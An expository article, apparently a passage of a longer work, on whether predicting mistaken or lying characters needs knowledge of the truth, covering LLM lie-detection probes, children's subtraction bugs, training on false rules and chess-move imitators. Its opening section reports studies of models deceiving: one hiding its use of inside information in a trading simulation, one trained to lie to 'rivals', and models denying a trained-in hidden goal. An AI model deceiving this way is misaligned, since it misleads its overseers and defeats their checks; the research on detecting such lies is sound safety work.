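Someone who knew only the payoffs, the mix and the receiver's beliefs could therefore predict much of a student's lie without seeing the draw. A language model that writes convincing lies for its characters may rely on this kind of knowledge. Researchers have used probes to test whether the model also represents the truth while it writes those lies.

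### From false statements to lies

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, expected a model's activations to contain information about whether a sentence is true, because that information helps the model predict the next sentence. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a sentence about the other planets.

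The researchers ran 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and inventions, through two small language models. They then trained a small neural-network classifier on the models' activations for five of the topics and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was right 71 per cent of the time with OPT-6.7b and 83 per cent with Llama 2 7B. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With Llama 2, its accuracy was 92 per cent on cities but only 69 per cent on chemical elements, perhaps because the model's training data contained less about them.

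Azaria and Mitchell also asked OPT which sentences were true, after showing it a few labelled examples. It was right about 54 per cent of the time, less often than the classifier that read its activations. On 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, the best version of the classifier was right 64 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent after they adjusted its threshold. Despite the paper's title, nobody had told either model to lie, and OPT's false sentences were mistakes. The experiment tested the classifier on new topics but not on new kinds of lie.

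Later work studied deliberate deception. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes a model that played a stock trader in a simulation and planned to hide its use of inside information by crediting a trade to market analysis. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested linear probes on similar cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that these probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception absent from their training examples.

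However, Goldowsky-Dill's training examples leave it unclear what the probes learned. For one probe, the researchers put the same scientific facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. Because every fact was true, the probe could learn from these examples what a model's activations look like under an instruction to deceive, but not how true statements differ from false ones. For the other probe, they used short scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

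von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt both probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and tried them on something new. They gave the model a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that made it a flat-earther, a medieval physician or one of thirteen other characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. They then asked it yes-or-no questions on which the character is wrong, and collected the correct answers from the same model as an ordinary assistant. The table gives the AUROC for ranking correct answers above false ones.

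| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Correct answer breaks a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts, with instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
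| True and false facts, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Every probe scores well in the first column, but a probe could do so by recognising the prompt, since every false answer followed a character's prompt and every correct one followed the assistant's. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the character's prompt, the first probe scored slightly below chance. The last column comes from a test that asks the model to solve a sum such as 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting instruction, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it. The first three probes tended to rank the wrong answer higher, so they had partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions.

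The researchers designed the fourth probe to ignore obedience, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 is more informative, because its training included no flat-earthers or medieval physicians. It shows that Llama's activations differ between correct and false answers even after a prompt that calls for false ones. On two of Google's Gemma models, the same kind of probe scored at least 0.900 in both of the first two tests. But these characters are poor examples of liars. A flat-earther believes what he says, and von Klinski and his co-authors call his answers lies only because they contradict the model's answers as an ordinary assistant.

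### Falsehood, intent or manner

A probe that catches lies may be detecting that a statement is false, that the model is trying to deceive, or only that the model is talking the way deceivers talk. Most lies involve all three, so researchers need cases where only one or two are present.

One such case is a failed lie, where a model instructed to deceive gives the correct answer anyway. According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), the probes it tested detect the deceptive instructions but can't tell whether the deception succeeded. They could warn that a model is trying to deceive, but they couldn't be used to recover the truth from what it says. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also suggests that probes learn patterns of intent, because the choice of system prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance and the choice of training data only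 2.5 per cent. But the figures would look much the same if the probes had learned the wording of an instruction.

Style certainly affects the probes' results. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) gave Goldowsky-Dill's two probes honest texts with some of the surface features of deceptive ones, including sarcasm, recitation and translation, and the probes often flagged them as deceptive. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, probes trained only on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial changes of style. Adding training examples in four other styles made the probes work on styles absent from their training data, so this weakness seems fairly easy to repair.

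Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used the deceiver's manner instead of trying to remove it. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer ten questions as each of eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. They averaged the activations for each persona and calculated the directions in which the averages differed most. The leading direction separated the deceptive personas from the honest ones, and the model's default assistant was close to the honest group.

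They then took five collections of deceptive and honest answers, trained a probe on one collection at a time and tested it on the others. A probe that used only an answer's position along the first three persona directions usually had a higher AUROC on a new collection than one that used all the activations. The gains were largest where the ordinary probe had transferred badly, and some of the three-direction probes did worse than the ordinary ones on the collection they were trained on. Results on Llama 3-8B were broadly similar. These directions are very unlikely to be truth directions, because the deceptive personas mostly deceive by omission. The spin doctor, for example, stresses the favourable facts and doesn't mention the damaging ones, so every sentence may be true. Yet the directions also help to detect outright lies, which suggests that lying and deceiving by omission have something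 in common in the activations. The experiment can't show whether they share an aim or a way of speaking.

In Jayabahu's experiment, a system prompt states that an access flag is set to 0 or 1. The model should report the value truthfully if the user claims to be an ally and give the opposite value if the user claims to be a rival. Knowing the flag's true value provides a full bit of information about what such a liar tells a rival.

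Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe that had learned the flag's value from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it got almost everything backwards. With an ally, the true value and the value the model should report are always the same, so these conversations can't teach a probe to tell them apart, and the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. When Jayabahu trained the probe on both kinds of conversation, it scored 1.000, which showed that the true value was in the activations just before the model lied. However, the prompt had stated that value, so the probe may have found only a copy of the prompt. When models had to infer the flag's value instead, none of them lied reliably.

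Two other models in the same game gave every rival the same answer regardless of the flag's value, so about half of their answers to rivals were lies. Knowing the flag's value doesn't help predict a constant answer, yet a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals could still recover the value perfectly from the models' activations. The models needed the value to answer allies, and it was also available in conversations with rivals.

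Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, came close to ruling out manner as a clue to the lie. They had two models deny having the same hidden goal, which researchers had trained into only one of them, so the same denial was a lie from one model and true from the other. They also removed the models' written reasoning, which might have given the lie away. Their probe, a small transformer trained on 163,016 conversations, told the two denials apart with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94 per cent of the lies and flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. Earlier in the year, Alan Cooney and others had found probes ineffective on hidden goals.

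The wording can't explain this result, since it was the same for both models. But a model may react to any question about a goal it has, whether or not it then lies, and a probe could pick up that reaction. In many of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce such effects with a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" They fill in the model's reply as "Yes" in one case and "No" in the other, then use the difference between the two scores, which removes whatever the two cases have in common.

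## A pupil who subtracts by a wrong rule

A child who subtracts by a wrong method looks at the two numbers, does what he thinks his teacher showed him, and writes down the result. A liar's words depend on the truth because he is avoiding it, but the child doesn't use the right answer at all, so a predictor that knows his method doesn't need it either. Of all mistaken characters, he is the hardest case for the claim that predicting a mistake requires knowing the truth.

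Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, report that in their experience pupils follow procedures very well, but often the wrong ones. Teachers have often put the resulting mistakes down to carelessness instead. The paper describes a boy whose teacher spent much of a school year thinking that his arithmetic was random, as the researchers did at first. For 2,975 + 1,828 he wrote 3,191 instead of 4,803. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. From right to left, he wrote 1 for 5 + 8 = 13, 9 for 7 + 2, 1 for 9 + 8 = 17, and 3 for 2 + 1. The teacher concluded that he had trouble with word problems too, because the sum came from one and he had worked it out on scratch paper.

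In a 1978 paper, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton called faults of this kind bugs and described many that occur in subtraction. Brown and VanLehn write in *Repair Theory* (1980) that saying a pupil has a certain bug means predicting which problems he will get wrong and the digits of his wrong answers. They accepted a bug only if it could produce all of a pupil's answers on a test, so they were probably not reading patterns into random slips. By then their group had used computer programs to analyse several thousand tests, and few new bugs were turning up.

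### Two faults with the same answer

Suppose a pupil answers 52 − 37 = 25, when the right answer is 15. He may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top, so that 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2. Or he may be borrowing ten for the units column without reducing the tens column, so that 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2.

His next problem is 62 − 38, and the right answer is 24. If he takes the smaller digit from the larger, he will write 36, because 8 − 2 = 6 and 6 − 3 = 3. If he borrows without reducing the next column, he will write 34, because 12 − 8 = 4 and 6 − 3 = 3.

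The first problem couldn't separate the two faults because its units digits, 2 and 7, differ by five. If all pairs of units digits are equally common, this happens in one out of nine two-digit problems that need borrowing. *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education* (1982) describes how to avoid such coincidences by starting with the correct procedure, listing the plausible bugs at each step, and then writing a test whose answers reveal the bug.

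If both faults are equally likely after the first answer, the lowest possible log loss on the second is 1 bit. Giving the predictor the correct answer to 62 − 38, which is 24, leaves the loss at 1 bit, since neither fault leads to 24. Telling it which fault the pupil has reduces the loss to zero. The predictor therefore has to infer a rule that the pupil may never have put into words and certainly doesn't know is wrong. Brown and his co-authors remark that finding out what is wrong with a pupil's method is much harder than doing the sum. So predicting the pupil's answer requires knowing something he doesn't, and may take more skill than he has, but it doesn't require computing 24.

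### Running a rule and knowing that it is wrong

A few lines of code that take the smaller digit from the larger in every column would predict the pupil's answers perfectly, yet contain nothing about borrowing. The program would print 26 for 58 − 32, which is right, and 36 for 62 − 38, which is wrong, but nothing in it would distinguish the two cases. To represent the rule as faulty, a system needs more information, such as the correct rule or a record of which answers a teacher has marked wrong.

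Brown and his colleagues did represent the faults as faults, since they described each one as a small change to the correct procedure. That was useful for teaching, but predicting a pupil's next answer doesn't require it. (An adult who pretends to subtract badly is different, because she can do the sum correctly and has to hide it.)

The right rule would still help in three situations. One is when the predictor has seen little or none of the pupil's work. Brown and VanLehn tried to explain why certain bugs occur and others never do. They delete a piece of the correct procedure and follow what is left until it gets stuck, for instance because it calls for taking one away from a zero. They then patch the procedure with one of a small set of repairs so that it can continue. Each combination of a deletion and a permitted repair should be a bug that some child has. The deletions are only a way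 of listing the incomplete procedures that children might have, and Brown and VanLehn do not assume that the child once knew the correct procedure and forgot part of it.

Young and O'Shea (1981) had some success with a simpler scheme. They wrote the correct method of subtraction as a set of rules, then left rules out or added rules from other kinds of arithmetic. The altered rule sets accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that ten-year-olds made on more than 1,500 problems, not counting errors in basic number facts. Someone who knows how to subtract can therefore make good guesses about how a new pupil will go wrong. But a predictor that has seen the work of many pupils could instead learn which bugs are common, and after it sees a few of a new pupil's answers, its first guess about that pupil hardly matters.

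Knowing the right rule also helps if the pupil is inconsistent. Suppose he takes the smaller digit from the larger four times in five, and otherwise subtracts correctly. A predictor that can run both rules has an average loss of 0.72 bits per problem. One that can run only the wrong rule can do no better than spread the remaining fifth of its probability evenly over the other 99 answers from 0 to 99, which gives an average loss of about 2.05 bits. Knowing the right answer lowers the loss by about 1.3 bits here only because the pupil sometimes gives that answer.

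Finally, the right rule may help to predict what follows the pupil's answer, such as a teacher's note saying "No, it's 24".

Real children's errors are harder to diagnose than those in the example. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that researchers' programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed on about half of the children. Some of these children may have had a bug that was not on the programs' lists, while others may have changed methods during the test or made slips.

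### Language models as pupils

Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026), in *MalruleLib*, tested whether language models can do what these programs did. They took 101 wrong rules from research on mathematics teaching and turned each into a program. One rule is to borrow without reducing the next column, which gives 561 − 526 = 45 instead of 35. They showed a model one problem with the wrong answer that a rule produces, and asked how the pupil who gave that answer would answer a second problem. The second problem had either the same form with different numbers or a different form, such as a word problem. They also asked the models to solve the problems correctly, and to apply a wrong rule described in words.

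The table gives the percentage of correct solutions in the first column and of correctly predicted wrong answers in the others.

| Model | Solves the problem | Predicts the pupil, same form | Predicts the pupil, new form | Applies a described rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.0 | 77.1 | 56.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-80B-Think | 70.1 | 74.2 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70.4 | 47.7 | 34.6 | 39.6 |
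| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 25.3 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Average of nine models | 65.7 | 56.1 | 40.5 | 32.3 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reproduced a pupil's error on problems of the same form more often than it solved problems correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest that copying an error pattern can be easier than doing the mathematics. The result is consistent with a model being able to apply a wrong rule without being able to apply the right one, but it doesn't prove this, because the averages don't show whether the model predicted the wrong answer on the same problems it failed to solve.

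Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, solved nearly two-thirds of the problems but predicted the pupil's answers on fewer than a fifth of those in a new form. So knowing the right answers isn't enough to predict the wrong ones, and may get in the way. Chen and colleagues point out that developers train assistants to correct misconceptions rather than act them out, and that the training data contains far more correct working than consistent incorrect working. That would help explain why the models did worst when the prompt described the misconception outright. When the researchers showed the models the pupil's working as well as his answer, average accuracy on problems in a new form rose from 40.5 to 46.5 per cent.

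The problems in a new form also show which parts of the truth a predictor does need. In one example, a pupil who believes that √(a² + b²) equals a + b is asked how far he is from his starting point after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. He will answer 11, while the true distance is about 8.5. To predict his answer, a model must recognise, as he does, that the question calls for the square root of 8² + 3², and then apply his mistaken rule. It doesn't need to find the true distance.

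Further training seems to help, so most of these low scores probably don't reflect a fixed limit. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) notes that researchers working on misconceptions in mathematics typically fine-tune a model to predict pupils' errors. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) do this with artificial examples, built by checking wrong answers and misconceptions against each other. They report that the training made models better at giving the wrong answer a misconception leads to and at working out the misconception from the answer.

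However, the pupils in *MalruleLib* are programs that always apply their rules consistently. The older diagnostic programs failed to diagnose many real children, so a model that predicts these artificial pupils well might do considerably worse on real homework.

### One false rule or many random errors

A language model usually learns from a mix of right and wrong answers, often with no sign of which is which. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a single-author preprint, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models trained on such a mix still come to favor the right answers. He trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

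In one set of texts the errors were random. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but a wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. In another set, a single false rule produced all the errors in problems of a given type. A pupil who multiplies only the first term in the bracket would turn 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and always get 2x + 5.

Krestnikov shows that checking whether a model gives the correct solution more probability than a wrong one is a biased test when there are many possible errors. Suppose a problem has ten equally likely wrong answers, and a model has learned only that half of all answers are correct. It gives the correct answer 50 per cent and each wrong one 5 per cent. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as each wrong one, even though the wrong answers together are just as likely as the correct one. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the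 wrong solutions the error generator could have produced, 12 per problem on average, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50 per cent on this measure, however many errors are possible.

The table compares this share with the biased test. All figures are percentages, averaged over four training runs.

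| Parameters | Random errors, biased test | Random errors, correct share | One false rule, correct share | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0 per cent of the probability to the correct solution, a real but modest advantage. The share was 59.4 per cent at the same size with a second set of texts, in which each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution but not both. The smaller models scored below 50 per cent on the main texts, partly because they spread probability over solutions that never occurred. When Krestnikov trained models on arithmetic with no errors, the correct share was 99.7 per cent at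 86 million parameters but 64.1 per cent at 3.5 million.

Against one consistent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size. Its share was between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent, below half mostly because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average. These models process text one character at a time, and a solution's probability is the product of its characters' probabilities, so shorter solutions tend to be more probable. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the correct share rose to between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent.

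We would expect this from log loss, since exactly half of the solutions to each problem are correct. The extra nine points with random errors are a small failure to fit the text, about 0.02 bits per problem. A rule that many people share does not cancel out as their random errors can. In the smallest models, when four-fifths of the solutions followed the false rule, the false solution beat the correct one in 90 per cent of comparisons. The biased test is fair here because there was only one wrong solution to compare.

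One false rule didn't fit the pattern. It added a fixed number to the first product in a calculation and left every later step correct. The correct share against this rule was 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million, with solutions of almost equal length. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it remains unclear why models treat some consistent false rules as equal to the truth and not others.

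### What Krestnikov withdrew

An earlier version of the paper gave a more ambitious explanation, which the title still reflects. Predicting text well is mathematically the same as compressing it well, and the right rule of arithmetic is shorter than a list of random errors, so perhaps training favours whichever set of answers has the shorter description. Krestnikov had supported this by mixing several false rules and choosing among them at random. When the number of false rules went from one to two, the correct solution's success in the biased test rose from 47 to 79 per cent. But its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent, so the rise came entirely from dividing the wrong answers between two rules.

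A second experiment varied the number of constants a single false rule had to store from 1 to 64. If longer descriptions disadvantaged a rule, the correct share should have risen with the number of constants. In the largest model, it fell from 55.6 per cent with one constant to between 51 and 53 per cent with more. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference for truth grows with the length of the false rule's description, and now treats compression as the motivation for the work, not as a mechanism the experiments measured.

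The correct share did change with how predictable the errors were. Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on calculations whose false answers were off by one of ten fixed amounts. The last digit of one number in the problem determined the amount, so a model could learn to predict the false answer. The correct share was then 43 to 45 per cent, compared with 54 to 57 per cent for random errors and about 50 per cent for one false rule. When the amount depended on two or three digits, which was harder for the models to learn, the share was 48 to 49 per cent.

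When Krestnikov compared the correct answer only with the false answer that the digit picked out, the correct answer still had 65 per cent of the probability in a model with 474 million parameters. The results therefore don't show that these models came to prefer the false answer. The correct answer's low share across the whole family came from probability on the other false answers, which may only reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic. The experiment can't distinguish this from a shift towards the false rule. The models are also far smaller than commercial ones, and the paper makes no claims about those.

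### When the text shows who is speaking

In Krestnikov's texts, nothing before a solution indicates whether it will be right. A predictor of real text often has some idea whether the pupil or the teacher is speaking, and so which rule to expect. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) studied this with an artificial arithmetic in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Each equation begins with the name of a speaker and contains an invented operation. Every operation has two meanings, one of which the researchers pick at random and call true. If the true meaning is addition and the false one subtraction, a truthful speaker will usually complete "3 op 2" with 5 and an untruthful one with 1. Truthful speakers use the true meaning at least 80 per cent of the time, and untruthful ones at most 20 per cent.

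Joshi and colleagues trained a small transformer on equations from seven speakers, four of whom never used one of the four operations during training. They then tested how the model predicted these four speakers would use the missing operation. It predicted that the speaker who had been truthful on the other three operations would be truthful on this one too, and likewise for the untruthful speaker. In a second set of texts, the three speakers who used all four operations were each right about a different pair of them, so there was no group of generally truthful speakers. The model's predictions then followed no clear pattern, and it predicted wrong answers even for the most truthful of the four speakers with a missing operation.

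Since the researchers chose the true meanings at random, nothing about the arithmetic could mark them as true. The model could learn only which answers tend to come from the same speakers. A predictor could represent something like faultiness this way, without any label, by grouping a pupil's wrong rule with the other mistakes made by people who use it. But the model would be learning who agrees with whom, which matches the truth only if the people who are right tend to resemble one another.

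Joshi and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations just before it answered, to see whether it had computed both answers. For the least truthful speaker, one probe found the true answer 93 per cent of the time and another found the false answer 96 per cent of the time. For the most truthful speaker, the figures were 100 and 79 per cent. Probes trained to find the answer to an unrelated operation were right at most 48 per cent of the time, so the high scores don't just come from the probes doing the arithmetic. The researchers conclude that the model computes both answers and then picks the one that suits the speaker.

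Computing the true answer helped the model predict both kinds of speaker, because truthful speakers gave it most of the time and even the untruthful ones gave it occasionally, like the pupil who subtracts correctly on one problem in five. The experiment also made the task easier by naming the speaker and by making the two answers about equally hard to compute. In school subtraction, the wrong rule is often simpler than the right one, and a small model might learn it and never learn to borrow.

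In the same paper, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, the early chatbot-style Alpaca, on correct answers to questions that people often get wrong. Its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from the same collection rose from 32 to 58 per cent, as judged by the researchers themselves. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced the share to 7 per cent. The training answers contained no facts that would help with the new questions, so the researchers argue that fine-tuning changed which of its existing answers the model gave. Some of the gain may have come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often correct because many of the questions rest on a false assumption. On 83 questions from a different collection, training on the correct answers raised the share only from 54 to 59 per cent, which is well within the margin of error.

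## Chess players who blunder

A chess player looks for the best move and often finds it, so his moves depend partly on which move is best, whereas a pupil who subtracts by a wrong rule makes no use of the right answer. Chess also lets researchers measure a program's predictions and its skill separately, by counting how often it predicts the move a person played and how many games it wins. They judge single moves with engines, which are programs such as Stockfish that play far better than any human.

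As with prime factors, the position on the board already determines the best move, so a predictor that misses it lacks computation, not information.

Most of this research uses games from Lichess, a free website that gives every player a rating. Winning raises the rating and losing lowers it. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 per cent of the available points. In 2020 the average rating was 1525, with 5 per cent of players below 1000 and 10 per cent above 2000.

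### Predicting the next move

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) presents Maia, a set of nine neural networks trained to predict human chess moves. Each network was trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating range, from the 1100s to the 1900s. Given the position and each side's last six moves, it predicts the next move and who will win. The training data did not label which moves were good. The researchers tested the networks on new games, excluding opening moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

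| Network | Rating range it predicts best | Moves matched in that range |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200s | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400s | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700s | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800s | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900s | 52.9% |

The lowest rate for any network in the nine ranges was 46 per cent, when Maia 1900 predicted players in the 1100s.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also used Stockfish to predict people's moves, which shows how far good chess alone helps. They tested versions that were limited in how many moves ahead they could look, and the strongest was generally the best predictor, even for fairly weak players. It matched 41 per cent of the moves of players rated in the 1900s and about 36 per cent for those in the 1100s. So a good move is a reasonable guess at what a weak player will do, but every Maia network did better at every rating from the 1100s to the 1900s. When the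 researchers let Maia look ahead before predicting, its match rate fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because it then found good moves that the players had missed.

Maia also predicts many mistakes. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25 per cent of the time. In one position, the networks predict a tempting but wrong pawn move only for players rated below about 1500.

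Predicting a blunder is different from recognising it as one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained separate networks to forecast whether a player's next move would be a blunder, which they defined as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. Stockfish supplied the labels. On a test set in which half the moves were blunders, a network given only the board was right 67.7 per cent of the time. With the players' ratings, their remaining time and Stockfish's evaluation of the position as well, accuracy rose to 71.7 per cent. The move-predicting networks did far worse at this task. That fits the idea that a network can predict an error without marking it as an error, but the evidence is weak, since only the specialised networks learned from Stockfish's labels.

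Later systems take the players' ratings as an input, so one model covers every level. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a model trained on 169 million games. Allie, from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), is a language model with 355 million parameters, trained on 91 million games written as sequences of moves. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained Maia-3 on games from January 2023 to July 2025 and compared the systems on 884,049 positions from fast games. The original Maia matched 51.6 per cent of the players' moves, Maia-2 52.0, Allie 55.7 and Maia-3 57.1. GPT-3.5, a general language model that read the games as text, matched 53.7 per cent. In June 2026, *Matilda* still called Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves.

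No predictor of an amateur's moves could get near 100 per cent accuracy. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same amateur doesn't always play the same move in the same position.

Looking ahead helps more when predicting stronger players. It made Allie slightly better at predicting players rated 2300 and above, who more often play the good moves that a search finds.

### How well the imitators play

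Anderson and colleagues noticed that each Maia plays better than the people it learned from. It always plays the move it predicts is most likely. They compare this to facing a committee of players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Lichess has rated Maia 1100 at 1510 in rapid games and, at other times, 1459 in blitz and 1582 in classical.

Zhang, Jacob and their co-authors measured a smaller gain. They had Maia and several versions of Allie play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. For Maia, they used the network closest to the opponent's rating. The table gives the rating each system's results correspond to.

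| System | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, likeliest move | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, random choice by probability, set to the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, likeliest move, set to a rating of 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |

Against the strongest opponents, Maia 1900 played well above the level of the players rated in the 1900s it had learned from. Allie was about as strong as the weak players it imitated but 364 points below the strong ones. It gained 124 points when it played its most likely move instead of choosing at random, but it was still 240 points short. Allie often predicts what a player rated 2500 will do, but it can't find enough of the moves to play as well as one, so in this case the predictor has less chess knowledge than the character.

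### Temperature

A program can generate text or moves by sampling, which means drawing at random according to a model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, written τ, changes the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each one to the power 1/τ and then rescales them to add up to 1.

At a temperature of 1, the program chooses each move with the probability the model gives it. If the model gives three moves 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the program chooses them about 78, 20 and 2 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and chooses the first 99.9 per cent of the time at 0.1. Near zero, it almost always chooses the most likely move. Lowering the temperature does not teach the model anything, because its stored probabilities stay the same.

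### Three players and three positions

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ask in *Transcendence* when a model trained only to imitate a group of players can outplay the best of them. Their first result, Proposition 1, is that the model can't do this if its moves are sampled at a temperature of 1, however well it predicts the players' moves.

The proof assumes that all the players face the same positions and that each is equally likely to have supplied any given move. If player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x), and there are k players, then a perfect predictor gives that move the average probability

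f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x).

If each move has a score for its quality, a player's expected score is the sum of the moves' scores weighted by the player's probability of making each one. Because the predictor averages the players' probabilities, its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best player's.

Always taking the most likely move avoids this limit. Suppose three players each face the same three positions. Each blunders in a different position and plays the best move in the other two, so each scores 2/3. Two of the three players choose the best move in every position, so a perfect predictor gives the best move a probability of 2/3. Sampling from these probabilities scores 2/3 on average, the same as the players, while always taking the most likely move scores 3/3.

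Now suppose that all three players make the same blunder in the first position and play well in the others. The predictor gives that blunder a probability of 1, so sampling and taking the most likely move both score 2/3. The shared blunder is easier to predict because the log loss is zero, whereas in the first case even a perfect predictor loses about 0.92 bits per move, since it has no information about whose move comes next. As with a single false rule in arithmetic, training on the shared blunder doesn't push the predictor toward the right answer.

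Zhang, Zhu and their co-authors prove that sampling at low enough temperatures beats the best player if and only if always choosing the most likely move does (Proposition 2). This can happen with a single player. If that player chooses at random among 30 legal moves 60 per cent of the time and otherwise plays the single best move, the best move has a probability of 42 per cent and every other move 2 per cent, so the most likely move is always right (Proposition 3). The most likely move is also always right with several players who are each perfect in their own kind of position and play at random elsewhere (Proposition 4).

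None of this requires the predictor to understand chess. In the example with three players, a table of how often each move was played in each position would beat all of them.

### Testing it on real players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues then trained language models with 50 million parameters on Lichess games from January to October 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. Each game was a string of characters, and the models learned to predict the next character. The training data did not include the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

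To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three Stockfish levels. They had already rated those levels by having them play the Maia bots on Lichess. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. As Proposition 1 would suggest, neither model surpassed its players at a temperature of 1. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature.

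The researchers analysed 100 games that the first model played at the lowest temperature. Compared with sampling at a temperature of 1, the low temperature raised the model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. The gain was uneven, exceeding five points in some positions, as one would expect if a weak player's main problem is the occasional blunder that most others would avoid. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's top-ranked move rose from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. A model can therefore outplay everyone it learned from and still miss the top-ranked move more than two-thirds of the time, although in many positions another move is nearly as good.

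Zhang, Zhu and their co-authors attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. If a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes scattered extra mistakes, averaging removes many of those mistakes. Players rated 1500 may differ less from one another, so their errors would not cancel as well. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves in the training games became less varied as the rating limit rose. But these were mainly openings and endgames, since most middlegame positions occur only once, and with only three models it is hard to separate the effect of diversity from other causes.

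### When most of the crowd is wrong

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied the same effect with invented facts, so that the models couldn't already know the answers. They created artificial experts, each with a mix of true and false beliefs, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on what the experts wrote. When each expert was right about only a fifth of the facts and their errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts and always choosing its likeliest answer was right more than 80 per cent of the time. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the experts. The right answer can be the most common one even if only a fifth of the experts give it, because their errors, like random errors in arithmetic, are scattered across different wrong answers.

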